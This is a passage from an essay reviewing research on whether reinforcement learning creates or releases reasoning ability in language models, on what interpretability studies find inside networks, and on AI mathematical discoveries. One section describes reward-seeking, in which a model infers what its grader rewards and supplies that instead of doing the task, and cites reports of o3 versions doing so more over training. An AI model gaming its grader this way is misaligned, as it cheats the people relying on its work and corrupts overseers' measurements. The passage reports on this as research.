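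4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the right attempts become more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

Nobody shows the model a correct solution, and the program doesn't check the reasoning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that, because of the third step, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, since the average and every score are then 0. The method can therefore only reinforce what the model already does at least occasionally.

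### Success after many attempts

To find out what a model can do occasionally, researchers let it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model solves each of five problems 10% of the time and never solves the other five. Its average pass@1 is 5%. With 100 attempts it almost certainly solves each of the first five, since 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003, so its pass@100 is 50%. After training, it solves each of the first five 90% of the time and still never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is now 45%, but its pass@100 is still 50%. Training has made the model more reliable on the five problems it could already solve, but it still can't solve any new ones.

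Training can also narrow what a model can do. For example, a model might be able to solve five of ten problems within 100 attempts before training, but rarely on the first. If training raised its success rate to 95% on four of them but left it unable to solve the fifth, its pass@1 (the share of problems solved on a single attempt) would rise to 38%, while its pass@100 (the share solved within 100 attempts) would fall from 50% to 40%.

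Real models often behave like this. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Over one full training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

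With so many attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning in the original model's rare correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve in a school mathematics test. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a program has to pass a series of tests and is very unlikely to do so by luck.

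"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that current reinforcement learning makes models find good solutions more often, but that the original model limits which problems they can solve. Distillation, here training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, did not have this limit. A distilled model solved more problems than its original at every number of attempts.

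This is good evidence that pretraining supplies more mathematical ability than a model's first answers suggest. But an ability that shows up once in a thousand attempts is of little use unless there is a way to identify the correct one. Programmers can check each attempt by running tests, but people asking for medical advice have no similar way to check the answers. So even if reinforcement learning only released existing abilities, it would still make models much more useful.

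### Longer and more varied training

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL project trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, for thousands of steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Its researchers argued that the trained model learned to solve problems that the original model failed to solve in many attempts.

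Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested this with far more attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 per question depending on the benchmark. With that many attempts, the original model also showed some of the abilities that training had seemed to add. On a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the original model also solved every puzzle given 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the original model overtook the trained one.

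| Puzzle | Attempts | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Leg counting | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the original never solved, and failed on 175 that the original did solve. The original had solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841, so the trained model lost about 7% of the solved questions and gained about 6% of the failed ones. Wu and colleagues emphasise that losses outnumber gains by more than three to one, but this is largely because the original had solved about three times as many questions as it had failed. Training made the model much more reliable, but it also added some abilities and removed others.

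Further training does not always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues also trained the same model in two ways on the same set of mathematics problems. Training it to imitate written solutions preserved or increased the number of questions it could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. On one of these, the model trained by imitation solved 67% of the questions within 256 attempts, compared with 55% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

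Part of the problem may be that the model makes too few attempts in training. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem and continued training it with 512. It started to improve again, though only slightly. The extra attempts may have helped by making it more likely that the model would produce a success to learn from. By the pass@k formula, a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has about a 3% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 512.

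Cai and colleagues instead gave the model some help. In each of three rounds, they had it attempt every training problem up to 256 times and chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to those problems, and the weaker model trained briefly on the solutions before reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

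Twenty worked solutions per round are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so the model probably already had most of what it needed. The rest came from a stronger model. The result shows that the limit of a model's ability can be raised, as the layered view requires, but not that a model can raise it without help.

### New procedures from old steps

A basic weakness of experiments on ordinary LLMs is that nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a network from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace one string of letters with another. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". In pretraining, the network saw only single steps, so it could turn "bae" into "bc" and then "bc" into "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded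 it for reducing a long string to the right letter, with no credit for the steps in between.

The network could write only 256 tokens per attempt, too few to solve the harder strings one step at a time. Before reinforcement learning, it solved no problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned valid shortcuts such as turning "bae" directly into "a". It first got better at single steps, then began to combine them. It kept finding new shortcuts throughout training, but by the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

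When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the network only to copy its own successful attempts, it did not do nearly as well, because it also copied the invalid steps in them. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in the failures.

The same thing happened in an LLM with 4 billion weights that had to simplify logical circuits. It learned shortcuts that it had almost never produced before and used them on circuits with different variables. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required. But the limit on length accounts for part of the effect. The original models may have failed on the hardest problems because they reached that limit, and step-by-step solutions might have been enough if the limit had been higher.

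The network also rarely developed these shortcuts unless its pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. The same number of reductions scattered among other steps was not enough.

In another controlled experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning struggled to teach models a new method. The models had already learned to solve artificial arithmetic problems by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. Each method suited one of two types of problem. Reinforcement learning helped all the models with longer problems, but the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%, and neither discovered the other method. The mixed model did better because it already had both methods and learned when to use each.

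These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can join familiar steps into new procedures, but has trouble finding an approach that the model never tries. Whether training adds ability or releases it therefore depends partly on how long the problem is. Suppose that training raises a model's success rate at each step from 50% to 95%. On a ten-step problem, the untrained model succeeds about once in a thousand attempts and the trained one 60% of the time, so training seems to have released an ability the model already had. On a forty-step problem, the trained model succeeds 13% of the time, but the untrained one would need about a trillion attempts to succeed once, so in a test of only a few thousand attempts the same improvement looks like a new ability.

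Yue and colleagues' conclusion may therefore hold for the problems they tested but not for harder ones. Most of these experiments also used models with at most 32 billion weights, while companies train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning.

### How little the weights change

If post-training mostly redirects existing machinery, it may not need to change much of the network. An LLM stores most of its weights in large tables, and training adds a number to each entry. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. In the simplest kind of change, called a rank-one change, each added number is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so 8,000 numbers determine all 16 million changes.

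*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tests eight models and seven training methods, and finds that the largest rank-one part of the changes to a model's weights accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning. This part grows along a nearly straight line during training. By extending the line from an early stage, developers could speed up training by up to 2.5 times and keep more than 96% of the performance. Later training thus seems to push the model further in a direction it took near the start.

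Even random changes to a pretrained network's weights may improve its performance. *Neural Thickets* (2026) describes making such changes, testing the results, and combining the answers of the best versions. It reports that networks specialised for various tasks are common among those with weights close to the pretrained ones. A random change contains no knowledge of mathematics or programming, so if it makes a network better at either, the network must already have contained most of the skill. A supporter of the ensemble view would also expect this variety of specialists.

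These results strongly suggest that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, but they do not prove that reinforcement learning adds nothing important. In a model with 200 such tables, the rank-one changes would still contain 1.6 million numbers, or about three megabytes at two bytes each. The code that defines and trains a simple LLM takes up less than one megabyte. If a compact core exists, a change of this size would have plenty of room for it.

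Researchers can also steer a model by adding a pattern to its internal activity while it works, without changing its weights. If steering reproduced the gains from training, that would be very strong evidence that training releases existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so training had not made any of them newly solvable. But steering the original model recovered only a small part of the gain.

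The same paper separates improvements in reasoning from improvements in formatting. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the format that an automatic checker may require. After the model had apparently stopped improving, another 2,000 training steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%, judged leniently on format. Some improvement in reasoning therefore came late, and a shorter experiment would have missed it. Results on the 29 problems are weak evidence about harder mathematics, because the original model already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt.

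### Transfer between fields

The competing views disagree most about transfer, which here means what reinforcement learning in one field does for others. Large gains in many fields are not enough to show it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the ProRL model, gives average improvements on a single attempt in five fields:

| Field | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 54.8% |
| Science | 25.1% |
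| Following instructions | 18.1% |
| Mathematics | 14.7% |
| Programming | 13.9% |

The model trained on all five fields, so practice in each field could explain the entire gain there. To measure transfer, NVIDIA would have had to train one copy on mathematics alone and another on puzzles alone, then test both on all five. The results from Abdulsalam and colleagues are better evidence of transfer, but only from one way of simplifying circuits to a closely related one. *Select and Improve* also finds transfer from problems of two to five steps to problems of six to nine, but none from the type of problem that suits a model's method to the type that doesn't.

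Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a theoretical reason to expect wider transfer from more varied training. It introduces a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

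Suppose, for example, that a developer can run 10,000 attempts. With ten tasks, each gets 1,000 attempts, which may be plenty for the model to learn a special trick for each one. With 1,000 tasks, each gets only ten, and few of the tricks develop. In both cases, all 10,000 attempts reinforce a habit that helps with every task, such as checking the answer before giving it.

This gives some support to the layered view, because it means developers can make a model more general by adding tasks, without finding a new algorithm. But a strategy can be general without being what most people mean by intelligence. The best-known example is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward and provides that instead of doing the intended task. *Physics of RL*, which presents a toy model of the same process, finds that reward-seeking can win out even if it is very rare at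 the start, but that the rarer it is, the more varied the training must be.

Nobody knows how often this happens in practice. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. In December, the LessWrong writer vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). The theory predicts which strategies have an advantage, but the ones a model develops also depend on which ones it happens to try.

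### Whether training could discover the core

If varied training favours general strategies, enough of it might produce the core itself, as a commenter suggested to Steven Byrnes. The commenter argued that pretraining teaches a network many small algorithms, such as addition, that help it predict the next token. The core may be too complicated to learn that way. But a long chain of reasoning can combine the small algorithms in countless ways and store intermediate results, and reinforcement learning can gradually find the combinations that work best. Evolution found the core by brute force, so reinforcement learning might find it too.

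Byrnes replied that a learning algorithm can come from researchers, who run small experiments, puzzle over the results and try again, or from a blind search, which tries many designs and keeps the best. Every large-scale learning algorithm in AI so far, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer, came from researchers, although they have sometimes left a few settings to a search. He expects this to continue, and he would count LLMs as researchers if they did the research themselves.

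The commenter accepted the history but disagreed with the forecast, arguing that earlier searches were weak, while reinforcement learning on LLMs has found methods that solve olympiad problems. The commenter added that if a search did find the core, superintelligence might follow so quickly that the core would only ever be found once.

The history is weaker evidence than Byrnes suggests, since it consists of a small number of algorithms and searches that used little computing power. In-context learning is also a partial counterexample, since gradient descent produced it without any researcher designing it. Byrnes could answer that it is not a large-scale learning algorithm, because its results vanish with the context. His argument about continual learning implies that anything reinforcement learning found inside a chain of reasoning would have the same limitation.

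The blind spot in GRPO is a more practical obstacle. Reinforcement learning can reach the core only by a path on which each stage earns more reward than the last. The artificial language had such a path, because a shortcut that joins two steps is useful immediately. Neither of the one-method models in *Select and Improve* found such a path. Evolution had the same restriction and still produced human intelligence, so a path of some kind exists, but evolution was changing a brain that already learned throughout life.

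Some recent work falls between Byrnes's two categories. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), an LLM proposes new code for five components of a reinforcement learning algorithm, and an automatic search keeps the versions that do well. The system scores each version by using it to train an agent on a task several times from different random starting points and averaging the results. People chose the five components and the task, so the search is much narrower than a blind search for a new kind of learner. But the LLM writes the designs, and no person has to understand why the winning one works.

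The amount of compute needed to score each algorithm favours Byrnes, at least for now. A search can test thousands of algorithms if each trains a small agent in minutes, but not if each has to pretrain an LLM. However, if he is right that a system with the core could train on a single graphics card, candidates for the core would be among the designs that take the least compute to test.

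## What has been found inside the networks

If training has already produced a core of general intelligence, that core must be in the network's weights, and the network should use it for many unrelated tasks. Researchers can look for it in openly available models, where they can read and change every weight. Their findings are mainly evidence about whether the learned content includes a core, since the learning algorithm is in the training code rather than the weights.

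### How researchers look inside

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. Engineers understand the hardware that runs an LLM, and they chose its training objective. They know much less about the procedures that training has stored in the weights.

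A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each made up mainly of attention heads and neurons. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Neurons respond to patterns at a single position and influence what the network does next. A neuron's activation is how strongly it responds. A large model has one or two million neurons.

The simplest method is to record activations and train a small program, called a probe, to read something from them, such as the answer to a sum. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. To test whether a component is used, researchers switch it off, or ablate it, and see which tasks the network does worse. They can also replace the component's activation with the one it had on another prompt. If moving an activation from "2 + 3" into a run on "2 + 4" shifts the answer towards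 5, that component matters for the sum. By repeating such tests, researchers trace a circuit, the small set of components that accounts for most of the network's performance on a task.

### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) uses these methods to compare 46 tasks in six open models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers chose these four domains because each depends on a different network in the human brain.

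Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues scored every neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by an estimate of how strongly it affects the model's answer. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 for "keys" and 0.1 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the model's preference for "are". Its score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model.

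They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both tasks' lists by the number on at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain, meaning they shared about 23% of their top neurons, and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains, meaning they shared about 6%. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, nearly reproduced the four domains.

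Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by disrupting the top neurons for one task while the model did a different task. They gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the other prompt of the pair, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

| Source of the disrupted neurons | Number of tasks | Corresponding human brain network | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain (percentage points) | Fall in other domains (percentage points) |
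|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic, logic and code | 20 | Multiple demand | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Intuitive physics | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Theory of mind | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Both methods of intervening on the neurons produced the same pattern, but the accuracy drops differed in size. In one model, setting the neurons for formal reasoning to zero reduced accuracy on other formal tasks by 6.2 points, while replacing their activations with misleading ones reduced it by 32.9 points.

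Han and colleagues also asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Switching off its physical reasoning neurons instead left its grammar intact but led it to wrong conclusions.

Shared vocabulary does not seem to fully explain the groups. The social tasks mention feelings and the physical tasks mention materials, but grouping the tasks by the similarity of their wording reproduced the four domains much less well. GPT-2, a much smaller model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. The finer groups therefore seem to depend on a model's ability to solve the problems.

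### Comparison with the brain

The comparison with the brain is less direct than the comparison between tasks. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to brain networks based on what is generally known about each network, without scanning anyone. They acknowledge that researchers have never tested many of the 46 tasks against brain activity.

They regard the match as convergence, like the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds, and conclude that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. But LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up some of the divisions in human thought from that text rather than developing them independently.

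The human multiple-demand network is also more general than its LLM counterpart in the table. It helps with many kinds of difficult task, which makes it one of the brain's better candidates for a mechanism used across different kinds of reasoning. Disrupting its LLM counterpart, the neurons for arithmetic, logic and code, hardly affected physical or social reasoning.

An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), found less modularity. It compared circuits for five tasks that test the rules of language with circuits for five that test its use. The circuits for the rule-based tasks did not overlap especially much with one another, although they performed one another's tasks fairly well. The degree of modularity evidently depends on how researchers measure it. In Han and colleagues' own data, overlap within domains was 5.4 times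 overlap between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

### An ensemble built by one method

These results are evidence against the idea that LLMs rely mainly on a single learned problem-solver in every field. The trained networks look more like what the ensemble view describes. But the strict ensemble view is wrong about LLMs, because nobody designed the groups of neurons and one training method produced them all. Experience seems to build at least some of the specialised regions of the human brain in a similar way.

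Han and colleagues suggest that the groups form because running different computations on separate neurons keeps them from interfering. The same kind of interference causes catastrophic forgetting. If their explanation is right, a general learner would tend to form modules whenever it had to master many different tasks, as Steven Byrnes thinks the cortex does.

The data give the layered view some support, although it predicts more sharing between domains than was found. Two random lists, each containing 0.1% of a model's neurons, would overlap by about 0.05%, so the 3.0% overlap between domains is roughly 60 times the chance level. For the top 5% of neurons, the overlap is 10.2%, compared with about 2.6% by chance. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the sharing because the important neurons are concentrated in the same layers, but they still suggest that many neurons with smaller effects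 serve several kinds of reasoning.

### How a network continues a pattern

The best-understood example of general machinery is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the prompt is A B C A B. The next token should be C, because C followed B last time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a circuit that needs two attention heads in different layers:

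1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of C now carries the information that B came just before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the final B and searches the earlier positions for one whose record says B. The match is the position of C.
3. The induction head copies C to the final position, which makes C a more probable next token.

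Neither head can do this alone. The final B matches the first B directly, but the useful token is the one after the first B, and the earlier layer's record makes that token easy to find.

The circuit works for any tokens. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it completes "Harry Potter", "Marie Curie" and a random string in the same way, so the network has learned a general procedure, not just which words tend to go together. The circuit appears quite suddenly during training, at about the time that in-context learning improves sharply. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before the circuit appears grows with the square of the context length.

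Ablation confirms that models rely on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on artificial sequences that they could predict only by learning from the prompt. Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. The model with 3 billion weights also did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so larger models may have other ways of learning from a prompt.

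Many tasks use the same heads, which supports the layered view. But solving a new problem takes much more than copying what came next the last time, so if these heads are part of a core, they are a small part.

### Learning within a forward pass

Some networks may do something closer to real learning during a forward pass, a single run of the input through the network's layers. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reviews several explanations of in-context learning. In one of them, from 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that a network can carry out a form of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.

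The arithmetic is simple for a small case. Suppose the prompt gives two examples, in which 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, and asks what 3 becomes. An ordinary learning program could assume that the output is w times the input and start with w = 0. One step of gradient descent sets w to the step size multiplied by the sum of each input times its output. With a step size of 0.2,

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

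so the program predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

A simplified attention head can get the same answer without storing w anywhere. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, uses the results to weight the earlier outputs, and adds them up:

0.2 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 6.

This is the same calculation in a different order. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small networks on many problems of this kind, and their predictions came to closely match those of gradient descent. Training had therefore produced a learning algorithm inside the network, which is what a learned core would need to contain.

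It is less clear that LLMs do this, because the small networks had a simplified form of attention and were trained only on such problems. There is some indirect evidence that they do. A rare construction in the prompt influences a model's later output more than a common one does, and people show the same effect. This fits a learner that adjusts in proportion to its errors, because rare constructions are more surprising, but other mechanisms could also produce it.

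### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Addition has a short, exact procedure that children learn at school, so it is a good test of whether networks discover compact methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four LLMs with 6 to 70 billion weights and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each narrow down the answer.

For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers from 140 to 165. The only number that all three make more likely is 158, so together they produce the right answer even though no single neuron does the subtraction.

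In the main model, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for good performance. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of these neurons to a rule that a person would recognise. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model could often still answer correctly because other rules also applied. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support.

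A network that relied on Thane Ruthenis's vast collection of templates would look much like this. However, Nikankin and colleagues made the models answer immediately, in a single token. Most of these models also treat a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. A person who had to answer at once would also rely on rough estimates and memorised facts. The experiment does not show that a model lacks an exact method when it can write out its steps.

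In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something more like an algorithm in similar models. The models represent each number by its position on a line and on several dials, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. To add 86 and 16, a model in effect turns the dials for 86 by a further 16. The 100-number dial ends at 2, and the line puts the total at about 100, so the answer is 102. Removing the line and dials from a model's activations damaged addition about as much as removing everything the model had recorded about the number. The line and dials explained less about some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

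Both accounts may be right, since a rule such as "the answer ends in 8" could use information from a dial. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also notes that a model may contain both heuristics and exact methods.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written. The largest of the three Llama models they tested solved 75% of multiplication problems in symbols, 97% in Python code and 65% in words. Even so, a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When the model got a problem right in one format and wrong in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication.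 Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

The repair is less impressive than it sounds, because the copied activations may simply have contained the answer the successful run had already computed. But the shared neurons do show that the model doesn't learn arithmetic separately for each format. A collection of narrow rules can still be general enough to work on symbols, code and stories.

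### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would learn Newton's law by learning to predict orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even in systems that were not in its training data.

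Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, though a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have predicted the force easily, because it depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. When they used a program to find the formula that best fitted the predictions, they got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When they used the predictions of a simple learner that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

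A program that looks for formulas will find one for almost any set of bad predictions, so the five formulas probably don't mean that the network contained five theories of gravity. The poor predictions are better evidence that the network had not learned the law in a form it could reuse. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello, where networks often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the set of legal moves right, because they had learned enough about the board for the task they trained on.

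In a small additional test, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Their estimates of the other 440 were mostly poor. Newton's law was certainly in their training data, so the difficulty was in recognising that it applied. Much stronger models have come out since.

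Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the original failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network started training with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary coordinates instead, and added small random errors to the training data so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

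What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, which matches Kepler's description of orbits. With only the last two, it represented the gravitational force in Newton's account almost perfectly. The version with the longer context made better predictions, so training did not push it toward Newton's account.

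Both versions found a compact description of the orbits, which shows that transformers can learn more than a collection of special cases. But Liu and colleagues chose the shorter context because they knew that two positions are enough to apply Newton's law, so people supplied the assumption that made the discovery possible. Those who think current systems lack a core of general intelligence would expect a system that had one to work out for itself which assumptions to try. Liu and colleagues also found the forces with a probe, and did not show that the network could use them in new problems.

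### Why a core could escape notice

Nobody can describe in advance what a core of general intelligence would do inside a network, so failing to find one is weak evidence that it isn't there. Researchers had such a description for induction heads, which is partly why they found them. *Language Models Compare Quantities* states that its methods cannot rule out exact computation even when a model is only comparing two quantities.

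The modularity study could also have missed a core because of how it scored neurons. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts of a pair scores zero, however important it is. If a general reasoning procedure worked the same way on "132 − 129" and "130 − 129", the comparison would cancel it out and leave only the neurons that handle the specific numbers. Han and colleagues also examined only neurons, and only at the last token before the answer. Induction heads, the clearest known case of a shared mechanism, are attention heads, so the study would not have found them.

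A more direct way to find good candidates for a core would be to look for components that, when switched off, make a model much worse at learning unfamiliar tasks in every field but leave its existing knowledge and skills intact. Tests on the 46 tasks could not reveal such components, because the models could already do those tasks.

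## Original research by AI systems

Until somebody finds such components, the best evidence that LLMs can go beyond their training comes from their original research. Several people who think a core is missing said years ago that original research would be the real test. In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics but did badly when researchers asked them to invent new AI methods.

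### What the sceptics predicted

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 conversation, Richard Ngo imagined a successor to GPT-3 that could debate with an economics professor and hold a reasonable position. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether its points would be new or ones it had read online. If it had read them, he thought, it could debate this way without being able to do science, like a person with an excellent memory and a small talent for paraphrase. But he said it would be "quite weird" if AIs that held humanlike conversations and ran their own companies stayed poor at science for long. He expected AIs to hold conversations well before they could do science, but to gain practical competence at about the same time as scientific ability.

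Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that an LLM's concepts are fixed and partial. In his view, an LLM can combine its concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions, but it cannot reshape them to fit a new context the way people do. He therefore expects LLMs to fail to recognise or use new analogies beyond some boundary, which he thinks lies well within what humans can do.

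In his debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen adds that the important ability is to get ideas "originarily", by working them out instead of copying them. An originary idea need not be new to the world. Children, for example, mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to the concept. Benson-Tilsen thinks that LLMs don't do this. He also thinks that when LLMs produce impressive output, we should lower our estimate of how much intelligence the task needs, so a list of solved problems would not by itself change his mind.

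Demski replies with an idea from their live debate, the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining things people already know. An AI that could derive all of it would answer experts' questions better than any expert, even without the creativity that Benson-Tilsen has in mind. In mathematics, however, every provable theorem follows from what mathematicians already accept, so the useful question is whether finding the proof took a new concept.

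### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. Shrinking the grid so that five steps make one unit raises the number of neighbours at distance 1 to 12. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. That makes about 6n pairs. By choosing the scale well, Erdős made the number of pairs grow faster than any fixed multiple of n. He believed no arrangement of points could make it grow as fast as n^1.01, or any other fixed power above 1.

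In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, with their reactions, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The argument starts from the fact that each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers form a system of degree 2, because each one is specified by two whole numbers. Mathematicians know many systems of higher degree.

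The natural way to extend Erdős's method is to choose one of these systems and take more and more of its points. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that every system gives about the same number of pairs this way, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead kept the limit on the size of the numbers fixed and used systems of higher and higher degree.

This works because of how prime numbers split into factors. In Erdős's system, 101 is the product of 10 + i and 10 − i. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (99 + 20i)/101, which is a step of length exactly 1. In suitable systems of higher degree, 101 splits into many such pairs of factors, and in each pair either factor can be divided by the other. With f pairs there are 2^f combinations, though not all give a usable step. If a system had n = 1,000^f points and each had 2^f partners, there would be about n^1.1 pairs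 of points at distance 1, since 2 is about 1,000^0.1. The actual exponent in the shorter proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture.

### A new concept or a new combination

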